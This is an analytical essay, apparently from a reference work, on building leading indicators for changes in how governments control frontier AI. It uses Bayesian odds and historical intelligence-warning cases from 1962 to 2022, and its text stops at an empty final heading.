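# Designing Leading Indicators for Shifts in the AI Governance Regime

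## What an indicator is and which changes it should detect

A leading indicator is an observable sign that comes before the change it points to. Economists watch building permits and factory hours to anticipate recessions, and intelligence services watch troop movements and changes of command to anticipate wars. American agencies made this kind of monitoring a formal discipline after the Soviet atomic test of 1949 and the North Korean invasion of 1950 surprised them, according to *Indicators In Intelligence Analysis*, a short history by The Steady State, a group of former US national security officials. The same method can help anyone who needs to know early how governments intend to treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

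On June 12, 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company had to switch off both models for all customers to comply. Four days later the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested that the episode might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). An observer could read these events as the start of a lasting system of control over frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable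 level of their time, or as a quarrel with one company that would have no lasting effect. What should that observer look for over the following months to tell which reading is right?

### The basic terms

The two readings are hypotheses. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his handbook for intelligence analysts, the CIA analyst Richards Heuer defines a hypothesis broadly as any potential explanation or conclusion to be tested against evidence. An indicator is an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that is more likely under one hypothesis than under its rivals. Its diagnosticity is how well it separates those rivals. In Heuer's example, a doctor learns from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but very little about which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause a fever.

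Naming an indicator in advance helps analysts avoid fooling themselves, because almost any event can be made to fit a favourite theory after it happens. Heuer argues that analysts find it harder to explain an event away if they have already written down that it would change their minds.

The base rate is how often the event occurs in comparable cases, whether or not an indicator gave a warning. A miss is an event that came without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning with no event after it. Lead time is the time between a warning and the event.

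The Leading Economic Index for the United States shows how these terms work in practice. The Conference Board, a business research group, builds it from ten series, including building permits, factory hours and new claims for unemployment insurance. The Conference Board's *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* puts the index's usual lead over turning points in the economy at around seven months. The index signals a recession when most of its components are weakening and it has fallen by more than 4.4 percent in six months. In December 2022 the index was falling, and Ozyildirim (2022), in *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession*, gave the Board's projection of a recession starting around the end of that year or in early 2023. No recession followed, and the Board had withdrawn the signal by February 2024. The National Bureau of Economic Research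 (NBER), whose committee dates US recessions, lists none after the one of February to April 2020. The index's 7.4 percent fall in March 2020 gave no lead time for that recession, because it came a month after NBER's date for the economy's peak.

The 2022 signal counts as a false alarm only because the Board had predicted a recession by a specific date. Without that date, its economists could still say the recession was coming.

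### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an indicator should move a belief. Its simplest version works with odds. If a hypothesis has probability *p*, the odds in its favour are *p* divided by 1 − *p*, so a probability of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then one multiplication:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose an observer uses comparable cases to give a lasting regime a prior probability of 10 percent. The observer then sees something that appears 80 percent of the time when such a regime is forming and 20 percent when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 4 gives revised odds of 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31 percent.

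Suppose ten of a hundred government orders against single companies grow into lasting regimes, and the indicator appears in eight of those ten and in eighteen of the other ninety. The indicator is four times as likely to appear when an order grows into a regime as when it doesn't, yet a regime follows in only eight of the twenty-six cases where it appears. The other eighteen are false alarms, which even a fairly good indicator will produce in large numbers when the event is rare.

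If an event is equally likely whether or not a regime is forming, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and observing the event leaves the odds unchanged, however startling it is. Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), a set of training slides from a firm that teaches analysts, defines an indicator of a phenomenon as a set of facts that would be very unlikely to occur together without it. That is half of what an analyst needs, because the facts must also be more likely when the phenomenon is present. A dramatic event is usually rare, and it may be rare under every hypothesis. If it has a 1 percent chance of happening when a regime is forming and a 1 percent chance when none is, its occurrence is not evidence either way.

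The ratio also depends on which rival hypothesis the analyst has in mind. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who worked on the agency's trials of the rule, gives an example in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*.

Suppose a large power has spent weeks threatening a small neighbour and now moves troops to the border. The movement barely changes an analyst's odds of invasion, even if war is imminent, because the threats have already ruled out ordinary peace. The remaining alternative is heavy pressure that stops short of invasion, and troops would go to the border in that case too, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The movement would be strong evidence of invasion if the alternative were ordinary peace.

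The export order against Anthropic has the same weakness. It was strong evidence that Washington was taking an interest in frontier models, but nobody in June 2026 doubted that. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* pointed out that relations between the government and the company were already so bad that an observer could hardly tell whether the order was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a disliked firm. A similar order against a company the government had no quarrel with would distinguish between those explanations much better.

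Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* also describes what happens when analysts combine many such judgements. A gambler draws chips from one of two boxes without knowing which. One box is 60 percent red and the other 40 percent red, and the rest of the chips are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red box by 0.6 / 0.4, or 3/2, and each blue chip multiplies them by 2/3. After twelve red and eight blue chips, the odds are (3/2)⁴, or a little over 5 to 1. University of Michigan students who played this game moved their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. They did the same with invented intelligence reports. When their own likelihood ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 on war, they typically settled on 2 to 1. Writing the ratios down and multiplying them corrects this.

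In the summer of 1967 a CIA team tried the method on the Cuban missile crisis. It set the odds in January 1962 at 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba, then went through the evidence that reached analysts that year. It gave each item a likelihood ratio and, where the source was doubtful, a reliability rating between 0 and 1, which it applied to the ratio as an exponent. Hints from Cubans that the island would soon be much stronger got a ratio of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.5, for an effective ratio of about 1.2. Signs of friction between Havana and Moscow lowered the odds of missiles by nearly as much. By mid-September the odds against missiles had fallen to 3 to 1, and by the end of the first week of October they were even.

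The people who ran this replay knew that the missiles had been there, so it is weak evidence that the method would have worked at the time. The result also depends on the starting odds. The year's evidence multiplied the odds by ten, so a team that began at 50 to 1 against would have ended at 5 to 1 against, a probability of about 17 percent. Zlotnick accepted this and thought that in many cases analysts could report only how far the evidence had shifted the odds.

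### Causes, forecasts and headlines

An indicator is often a symptom of the change, and people easily confuse it with a cause. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned several times that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. He meant to make their deployment less likely, but a mechanical user of Bayes' rule would raise the odds, reasoning that such warnings were likelier if missiles were on the way. Zlotnick advises analysts in this position to imagine that the odds were even before the event and ask what they would be after it. They can use the answer as the likelihood ratio.

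AI policy provides evidence of both causes and symptoms. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by a left-leaning think tank, traces the measures of 2026 back to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking ability. That announcement was a cause because it pushed officials to act. A government notice recruiting staff to test models would be a symptom, because officials write such notices after they have decided what to do. Causes tend to come earlier than symptoms, but they leave more room for the government to respond differently or not at all.

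A forecast is a probability that someone assigns to an outcome. The Conference Board's index was an indicator, and the Board's economists used it to forecast a recession by early 2023. Two people can agree on every indicator and still publish different forecasts because they started from different base rates.

The number of headlines can also mislead. Before 1962, American intelligence had collected more than 200 reports from agents and refugees of missiles in Cuba, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. The CIA team of 1967 decided to count several reports of one event as a single item, so that the most talked-about event would not carry the most weight. Fifty articles about the export order are likewise one observation. They may make an observer surer that the order exists, but the observer should not update the odds of a regime shift fifty times.

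### Three changes to detect

"Government control of AI" can mean at least three things, and an indicator of one may be useless for another.

Access control is a government restriction on who may use a model or obtain its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Licensing requires a developer to get government approval before building or releasing a model. Licensing is de facto when no law requires approval but firms cannot safely go without it. State control is government power over a company's own decisions, through ownership, contracts, compulsory orders or takeover.

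Press accounts in the summer of 2026 often conflated licensing with access control. Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, described governments that wanted a say in when frontier systems are released and who may use them, with the United States and China as the main examples. The timing of release falls under licensing and the choice of users under access control. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which is access control whatever other measures accompanied it.

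Each change can happen without the other two. The June order applied to models that Anthropic had already released, and it distinguished users by nationality. A government could keep such a rule for decades while developers released new models to its own citizens without asking permission.

Many countries license airliners without controlling access to them. A regulator certifies the design, and then any airline may buy the aircraft. The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 fell somewhere between licensing and access control. At the government's request, OpenAI first released the model on June 26 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Until then, the government had a say over both who used the model and its release, and afterwards only the precedent of approval remained.

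A state can exert control without permits or lists of permitted users. The Defense Department had been in dispute with Anthropic over contract terms since February, and had moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, months before any official restricted a model. This put pressure on the company's decisions but fell far short of controlling them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of how a single government-backed project might work, describes a stronger case, in which a government project absorbs most of the necessary computing resources. That could amount to a ban on frontier training anywhere else, even without literal nationalisation.

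Licensing and state control need to be distinguished because the same indicator can affect their odds differently. If a government starts hiring model examiners, the odds of licensing should rise, but the odds of state control might fall because a government that runs the laboratories has less need to inspect them.

### A working test of consolidation

Any of the three changes can arrive and then disappear. Consolidation is the passage of a measure from a single reversible act to a lasting rule that binds all comparable firms. The test for it here is this reference's own, and no agency or court has adopted it. A measure has consolidated when it

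- covers all comparable firms,
- rests on a published rule or a statute,
- has staff and a budget, and
- has survived a court challenge or a change of office-holder.

The June order met none of these conditions. It named one company, and the department that imposed it lifted it after eighteen days.

The voluntary framework that followed is a harder case. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had told a group led by the National Security Agency to design it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that participating companies give officials access to a new model up to thirty days before launch. The framework therefore has at least an institution behind it. But *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that it leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and that its designers built it around cooperative developers,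 not laboratories in rival countries. The government has not published the framework, and in October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models it covers.

There is a legal reason to require a published rule or statute. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit system without statutory authority, existing or new, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. A measure without such authority lasts as long as companies prefer not to sue.

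Survival is on the list because earlier AI measures met the other conditions fairly well and still did not last. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required every company training sufficiently large models to share its safety results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes it as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development. Trump revoked it when he returned to office. The AI Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide scheme for controlling exports of advanced chips, was a formal published regulation, but the new administration promised to replace it before deciding what the replacement would be, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's briefing *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

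One could fairly object that the test is too strict. The Center for American Progress holds that several steps have together created a licensing system in the United States, and that companies that saw what happened to Anthropic will comply without waiting for a statute. That may well be right, but it is a claim that the change has occurred, while the test is meant to show whether the change will last. Still, a secret regime that bound every company for ten years would fail the test throughout, and an analyst who relied on the test alone would miss it.

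The test is also slow, since the next change of office-holder may be years away. It therefore defines the outcome to forecast, and its conditions cannot serve as leading indicators. For example, a statute that requires approval is already licensing, so the useful signs of licensing come earlier, such as a committee vote on the bill or a line in a budget request.

### Why sudden change is hard to foresee

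Analysts have few cases to learn from. Zlotnick observes that in warning work, one hypothesis is usually that things will go on as they are, and that it is usually true. A forecaster who always predicts no change will be right almost every day but will miss the changes that matter. A fair test of an indicator has to follow many quiet situations to catch a few surprises, because nobody can pick out the surprises beforehand. For an event with no precedent, the base rate is a guess. The Soviet Union had never placed strategic missiles in a foreign country before 1962, so the CIA team could not base its 10 to 1 odds on a count of past cases. Analysts of AI policy are in much the same position.

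Governments also hide what they are doing. In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons after US intelligence had reported no indication of a test in the near term. Heuer's lesson from this is that anyone about to write that there is no evidence of something should ask whether they would expect to see evidence if it were true. The odds form shows how much the answer matters. Suppose that officials who are planning a licensing scheme in the open leave public traces nine times out of ten. The probability of seeing no traces is then 0.1 if there is a plan and, say, 1 if there is none, so a prior of 10 percent drops to about 1 percent. If the planners work in secret and leave traces only one time in ten, the probability of seeing no traces if there is a plan is 0.9, and the prior drops only to about 9 percent. The second case is closer to the American situation because the framework is unpublished.

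Companies also hold back information. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, notes that many of the most telling figures, such as the share of code that AI agents write inside a laboratory, are proprietary. It found no real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid capability gains, the kind of event that set off the measures of 2026. People can also avoid giving signs they know are being watched, and Pherson Associates warn analysts that their targets learn the indicators and adapt.

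The last difficulty is that the people whose decision matters may not have made it yet, so it would remain even if analysts could read every file. The slides from Pherson Associates borrow a distinction from Gregory Treverton, a scholar of intelligence, between puzzles, which have an answer somebody could find, such as the number of missiles on an island, and mysteries, which depend on choices still to come. Evidence about such choices becomes outdated. Zlotnick cites the Soviet assurances of summer 1962 that military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed them had no reason to treat them as permanent, since, as he puts it, "Governments do make new decisions and reconsider old ones." The executive order of June 2, 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new AI models, which an analyst could reasonably have counted as evidence that licensing was not coming. Ten days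 later the Commerce Department forced two models off the market, and the analyst would have had to reassess that evidence.

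## Military warning lists: Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Ukraine in 2022

A government planning to attack its neighbour must first take several steps, some of which are hard to hide. American and British intelligence agencies began listing such steps in about 1948, with the Soviet Union in mind. Cynthia Grabo, a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 who worked mostly on warning, wrote a classified textbook on the method, *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1972). She later condensed it and two further volumes into a public edition, *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002).

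### How analysts built the lists

Analysts started with what any country must do before it fights: supply its forces, move or at least alert them, and issue the order to attack. They then studied their adversary's doctrine and habits, which let them break a heading such as "mobilization of manpower" into a dozen or more actions observers could look for. Finally, they added what the adversary had done in a recent crisis. Grabo most valued crises that had ended in war, because when a crisis ends without war, nobody can be sure which of the observed moves were preparations to fight.

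The analysts also had to decide which steps deserved most attention. In *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, Patton writes that he and his colleagues in the American warning system asked which steps a government would take only, or mostly, after deciding to fight, and what information they would accept as evidence of each step. They also asked how to tell precautions from preparations for a deliberate attack.

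The US Air Force's *Indications List*, a declassified Cold War document, contains 373 numbered entries. The first 290 concern general war, and the rest concern an atomic air attack on the United States.

| Category | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| National defence | 174 | Military families leave border areas |
| Transport and communications | 35 | Crews lay double track at key rail points |
| Political | 30 | Moscow calls its diplomats to secret conferences |
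| Economic | 17 | Soviet buyers seek large amounts of dollars and pounds |
| Psychological | 11 | Propaganda dwells on the imminence of a Western attack |
| Subversive | 23 | Communist-led unions coordinate strikes in military industry |
| Atomic air attack | 83 | Large quantities of burn ointment arrive at a bomber base |

The entries vary in usefulness. Burn ointment is a strong indicator because few plans other than war would call for it at an airfield. But the first entry is an unusual increase in budgets, which could have many causes, and dozens of others use the words "unusual" or "increased" without giving a normal level. Training that finishes ahead of schedule appears three times, once each for the air, ground and naval forces, so an analyst who simply counted entries could record one Soviet decision as three signs of war.

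Many lists also sorted indicators by urgency. Patton describes four stages, from long-range actions that build up military strength to those immediately before an attack. The later compilers whom Grabo worked with dropped such stages. In 1956 the Soviet Union made all its preparations for crushing the Hungarian revolt in a few days, whereas some of the units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilized and gone to the border in early May. One regiment reportedly received its ammunition on May 9 and then had to give it back.

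The last step was to tell people what to look for, and Patton and his colleagues planned a separate list for each kind of source. Embassy staff in Moscow might notice closed subway stations or fire engines missing from their usual places, and Western rail travellers might see something from a train window. If analysts detected one major indicator, they would ask the field to search for others that should accompany it. A staff of 25 at the National Indications Center screened the results for a committee of senior officers, which met weekly and more often in a crisis. The committee sometimes sent a conclusion to the White House within an hour of being summoned.

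The lists were less orderly in practice. According to Grabo, an attaché abroad tended to treat the list as another document to keep in the safe, and found it too general to use. Headquarters could also lack basic knowledge when it needed it. During the Cuban missile crisis, reports came in that some Soviet units were at "combat readiness number one", and warning staff could not find out whether that was the highest or lowest state of readiness. Somebody found the answer after the crisis, in a Soviet document the Americans already had.

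### Grabo's idea of warning

Grabo distinguishes an indicator, a step that analysts expect an adversary to take, from an indication, which is evidence that the adversary is taking it. Even a major crisis produces only a fraction of the steps on a full list, and the best collection system detects only a fraction of those. An attack can therefore be imminent even when analysts have observed few items on the list. She did not think that ticking off items had ever produced a warning, or that it ever would. The KGB had a similar problem with its later Operation RYAN, which gathered signs of a Western nuclear strike.

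She saw a warning as a judgment of probability. Officials often demand proof that an attack is coming, but nobody can prove in advance what other people will decide. She recommended that analysts estimate the probability anyway, partly because doing so makes them look up precedents and consider possibilities they would otherwise miss. She also recommended a chronology that lists events by the date they happened, since reports of events from the same week may arrive months apart.

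Grabo claims that in crises a minority of individuals has often come closest to the truth while the majority in every agency was wrong. She partly blames bureaucracy. Agencies jointly reviewed almost no reports in 1950 but later reviewed nearly all of them, and a dissenting paper had to get past people who had already published the opposite opinion. This is plausible, but her evidence comes mostly from crises in which something happened. Histories rarely mention a minority that predicted an attack that never came, and without counting those cases one can't say how often dissenters should be believed. Her advice that officials ask for the minority view is still sound, because hearing it takes little effort.

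She also held that a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and knows that he has. Her example is Korea in 1950, where American forces detected Chinese troops in late October. On November 15 an interagency committee judged major Chinese intervention likely, but no one ordered the advance to stop or prepared a defence, and on November 26 the Chinese launched a massive offensive.

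### Czechoslovakia, 1968

Alexander Dubček became leader of the Czechoslovak Communist Party in January 1968 and began to allow free speech and real elections. Over the following months, Western intelligence watched the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies assemble an invasion force. A CIA overview of the agency's own performance (2009) describes what analysts saw.

In late March 1968, Soviet troops gathered along the border between Czechoslovakia and East Germany, which analysts saw as a preventive measure. On May 9 the CIA reported that Soviet troops in Poland were moving south towards the Czechoslovak border, and counted 39 divisions that Moscow could use. It concluded that Moscow was threatening force to make Dubček slow down. A series of military exercises followed. For the most ominous, which began on July 23, Moscow recalled reservists, took trucks from the civilian economy and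 mobilized forces from Latvia to Ukraine. By the end of July, most of the Soviet troops that had entered Czechoslovakia for an earlier exercise had left, but they stopped just outside the border, and the signs marking their routes back in were still up.

In early August 1968, the CIA's military analysts judged that the Soviet high command had made enough preparations to intervene if the political leaders thought it necessary. They were right, more than two weeks before the invasion. But Soviet leaders had just met Dubček, and the communiqué that followed was a bland statement of solidarity. The leaders then left for their August holidays. To most analysts, Dubček seemed to have won more time.

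The CIA's overview holds that the Soviet leaders made the final decision only on August 18. If so, the lead time was about two and a half weeks from the military preparations and about two days from the decision itself. A sudden silence in Soviet military communications across Central Europe revealed the decision. On August 20 CIA Director Richard Helms learned that the Soviet leaders had returned to Moscow for an urgent meeting, and he told President Johnson that an invasion was probably coming. Johnson replied, "Dick, that Moscow meeting is to talk about us." Johnson knew, but Helms did not, that the American and Soviet governments were due to announce arms control talks the next day. Soviet special forces landed at Prague airport on the night of August 20, and some 250,000 troops followed.

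Some evidence never reached senior officials, or reached them too late. An American satellite photographed airfields packed with aircraft, as well as Soviet vehicles painted with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones, but the Americans recovered the film canister only after the invasion. The crosses would have been unusually good evidence of a planned invasion, because troops sent only to frighten a neighbour don't need markings to avoid shooting at one another.

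Grabo writes that several other important items, highly relevant to Soviet intentions, apparently never reached senior intelligence officials, let alone policymakers. The volume of reporting was one reason, but she thought errors of judgment probably mattered more. *From Spring, into a Long Winter's Night*, an in-house history in the National Security Agency's Cryptologic Almanac, quotes the scholar Angelo Codevilla, who thought the intercepted conversations were relevant but so numerous that they confused even experienced analysts. It adds that the agencies had not yet developed a system for publishing a formal warning report.

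According to the same history, the deputy chief of the White House Situation Room and Walt Rostow, the president's national security adviser, were both convinced that an invasion was imminent but lacked the information to predict a date. Failure to deliver warnings therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

Historians disagree about whether this counts as a warning. The CIA overview maintains that ample and accurate strategic warning was given all summer and never withdrawn. *Mind games* (Brand, 2019) argues that analysts came to believe Moscow would not invade and kept that belief as contrary evidence grew. *Intelligence, warning, and policy* (Brand, 2021) accepts that agencies issued warnings but finds them too weak to change anyone's mind. The quotations in the CIA overview tend to support Brand. A May cable predicted no military measures, and the early August judgment depended on what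 the political leaders might deem necessary. Grabo singles out that kind of sentence as dangerous, because a busy reader can take "they can do it if they decide to" as reassurance that they have not decided.

The quiet of mid-August also misled people. Grabo observes that the last days before a surprise attack may bring fewer new signs than the preceding weeks, because the attacker has already finished preparing. Analysts who report only new signs will then suggest that the danger is fading, even though the troops have not withdrawn.

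### Ukraine, 2022

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, announced in April that its exercises were over, and left much of the heavy equipment behind. When the build-up resumed that autumn, an observer could reasonably have expected it to end the same way.

American and British services thought it would not. In early December 2021 the *Washington Post* reported an American assessment that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. Grabo would have recognized the indicators that officials made public over the winter. Russian forces moved into Belarus for joint exercises, within reach of Kyiv, and Reuters reported in late January that Russia had sent blood supplies to the border region. Blood keeps for only a few weeks and adds little to a show of force, so it was better evidence of a planned invasion than another tank battalion. On February 18, 2022 the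 US ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe estimated the Russian total at 169,000 to 190,000 personnel, up from about 100,000 at the end of January. President Biden said the same day that he was convinced President Putin had decided to invade.

Officials in Paris, Berlin and Kyiv could also see the troops. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, told Reuters in January that Russia was prepared to attack but he believed it had not yet decided to. He was in Kyiv when the invasion began on February 24. General Thierry Burkhard, then chief of the French defence staff, told *Le Monde* in March that the Americans had been right. French services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. President Zelensky complained in late January that foreign warnings were spreading panic, and Ukrainian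 officials argued that Russia had not yet formed the strike groups a full invasion would need.

Bayes' rule shows how analysts can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose everyone agreed that the winter's build-up was five times as likely if Russia meant to invade as if it was bluffing. An analyst who began at even odds would reach 5 to 1, a probability of 83 percent. One who began at 1 to 19, because an invasion seemed irrational, would reach 5 to 19, or about 21 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and the evidence was not quite identical, since Washington and London did not share every source with their allies. Still, the starting odds can account for much of the difference. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-Based Predictions of Military Escalation*, studied published expert forecasts and traced many of the mistaken ones to the reasoning that an invasion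 would do Russia more harm than good.

The French were largely right about how much an invasion would hurt Russia, but they wrongly assumed that Putin would see this too. To predict what a leader will do, an analyst needs the leader's own estimate of the consequences, which may be far less accurate than the analyst's.

The Americans foresaw the attack but misjudged what would follow. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, but it did not fall. In March, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted to senators that doubting the Ukrainians' will to fight had been "a bad assessment on my part." In *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), Cohen and O'Brien reviewed the work of prominent military analysts and found that they had exaggerated Russia's strength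 and paid too little attention to Ukraine's. The list of indicators could not have prevented these errors, because its entries concerned whether Russia would attack. Predicting the outcome of the war required separate evidence, much of it about Ukraine.

### Capability and intention

Under an old military maxim, intelligence officers should estimate what an enemy can do, not what he intends. Field commanders have good reason to follow it, but Grabo argues, and the Ukraine case supports her, that it fails in national policy, where officials want to know what will happen, and that capability is often no easier to measure than intent. Analysts underestimated the build-ups before the North Korean attack and the Chinese intervention of 1950, and training and morale are harder to measure than the number of divisions.

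She connects capability and intention through cost. States do not usually pay for a large and sudden build-up unless they expect to use it, so an extraordinary capability is often the best single sign of intention. The important exception, she adds, is that the other side may give in first. Patton saw a further limit in local crises, where preparations can be complete while political leaders have still decided nothing, leaving analysts to look only for signs of the decision. That was the situation over Czechoslovakia for most of August 1968. In 1973, Israeli analysts faced an Egyptian army whose exercises were hard to tell from preparations for war.

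### What a government must do before it licenses or takes over an industry

The compilers' first question applies to governments and AI companies. Before a government can license frontier models, it has to define which models need approval and choose an office to receive applications. It also needs examiners who can test the models, secure computers for the tests, a standard for refusing approval, and a penalty for any company that releases a model without permission.

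Most of these steps, like the Warsaw Pact's exercises, serve more than one purpose. A voluntary testing programme also needs a definition, an office, examiners and computers. The US government has had one since 2024, when its AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so hiring another fifty examiners would now be weak evidence that compulsory approval is coming. A refusal standard and a penalty would be stronger evidence, like the white crosses, because a government that relies on cooperation has little use for either. The most useful signs of licensing are therefore drafts of those two provisions and arguments among officials about who would hear a company's appeal.

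To take over an AI company, a government needs legal authority to override the owners, and either money to buy them out or a willingness to fight them in court. It also needs people who can run the company and secure the data centres and model weights. It must persuade the researchers to stay, whereas an army can compel conscripts to. Lawyers, bankers and security officials would all have to know, which makes complete secrecy unlikely. Threatening the company's contracts or taking a minority stake requires far fewer of these steps and would leave fewer signs.

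Access control may require almost no preparation. The Commerce Department already had its export powers when it issued the June order against Anthropic, and needed only a letter to use them. Even a complete list of necessary steps would have given little lead time, because most had been taken years earlier for other purposes. Patton worried about the same thing when missiles began to replace bombers, because an attacker with missiles needs less time between the decision and the strike and makes fewer visible preparations.

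When a government already has a power, an analyst has to look for signs of a decision to use it, such as an unscheduled meeting of the officials who would sign the order or a sudden demand for information from one company. Those signs may come only hours or days ahead. But the analyst can know in advance what the government could do, and the lesson of Ukraine is to take that possibility seriously even when using the power looks self-defeating. The government issued the June order even though it deprived American customers of the same models.

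## A missed attack and a false alarm: Israel in 1973 and the KGB's Operation RYAN

At about two in the afternoon on October 6, 1973, the Jewish fast of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Egyptian troops crossed the Suez Canal into the Sinai peninsula and Syrian tanks drove into the Golan Heights, both of which Israel had captured in 1967. Israeli military intelligence had watched the two armies gather at the front but had rated war unlikely until that morning.

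### The conception

The government set up an inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The Agranat Commission (1974) blamed the surprise largely on a belief known as "the conception", which had two premises:

- Egypt would not go to war until its air force could strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force by hitting its main airfields.
- Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

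If both are true and Egypt lacks the aircraft, there will be no war on either front. The reasoning was sensible, since Israel had destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967. According to the history *Israel's Wars 1947-1993*, the conception grew out of documents that a close aide of President Anwar Sadat passed to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service.

But Egyptian policy had changed. In October 1972 Sadat told his commanders to prepare for war with the weapons they had. Egypt could force a new round of diplomacy without defeating Israel, by holding a strip of the canal's far bank narrow enough for anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side to protect. Israeli analysts had identified a condition for a full-scale war, but Egypt was planning a limited one.

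By early October 1973 the forces at the front were larger than ever before and deployed in a way Israel had not seen. Its analysts concluded that Syria was preparing to defend itself and that Egypt was holding an exercise like those of earlier years. Two days before the attack, at least 93 percent of Egypt's officers did not know it was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. If Israel had overheard two of these officers discussing the exercise, the conversation would have been sincere and revealed nothing about Sadat's plans.

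The analysts also misapplied the premise that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. If that was true, any sign that Syria was about to attack was also a sign that Egypt was. They reasoned instead that Egypt would not attack, so the Syrian tanks must be there for defence. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that one intelligence officer who warned of a Syrian attack was reprimanded.

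Bayes' rule shows the harm in treating a premise as certain. Suppose an analyst is 95 percent sure that Egypt will not fight without the aircraft, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance of an attack if this is wrong. The probability of an attack is then 2.5 percent, or odds of 1 to 39. If the analyst sees a deployment that is ten times as likely before an attack as in an exercise, the odds rise to 10 to 39, a probability of about 20 percent, which would justify calling up some reserves. An analyst who was certain of the premise would start at zero and stay there whatever the Egyptian army did.

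### The spring alert and the inquiry

The analysts had recently been proved right about a similar warning. In the spring of 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in May. Major General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the army's readiness anyway. The alert lasted into the summer and cost tens of millions of Israeli pounds. No attack came, and Zeira's reputation rose. Historians still disagree about whether Sadat meant to attack in May.

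The same disagreement returned in October, and this time Zeira prevailed until the day of the war. The day before, his branch's summary still rated the probability of war as low, or even "lower than low". At about 4:30 a.m. on the day of the war, he reported that the enemy would attack at six that evening. The attack began at two in the afternoon.

The Agranat Commission found that Zeira had promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves in an orderly way, and that he had no grounds for such an absolute promise. The army had relied on it so completely that it had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with regular troops alone. The commission recommended that Zeira, his head of research and Elazar leave their posts. It thought Elazar should have proposed a partial mobilization at the start of that week, even without a clear warning of war.

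Later writers have disputed how much the conception explains. Hacohen (2020), in *The Yom Kippur War*, argues that the army's commanders welcomed the focus on intelligence because it hid their own poor preparation. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* defends the conception as the kind of working assumption every analyst must make. Analysts do need working assumptions, but they can abandon them when the evidence turns against them, and Zeira's branch did so only on the last morning.

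Israel had secret listening devices, the "special means", that tapped Egyptian communications. According to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, from June 1973 their operators switched them on only for a few hours every few weeks, to test them, and only Zeira could order their full use. In *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013), the historian Uri Bar-Joseph used declassified documents to show that Israel's leaders misunderstood whether the devices were working. He thinks this misunderstanding explains why Israel did not mobilize in time despite having so much information.

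Silence from the devices was evidence of peace only if they were switched on. Whether Zeira deliberately misled his superiors is still disputed. Raz's *The Voice is Dayan's Voice* re-examines that question and asks what chance the devices had of preventing the surprise. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) describes a psychological study that attributes Zeira's behaviour partly to a low tolerance for ambiguity.

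### When a necessary condition misleads

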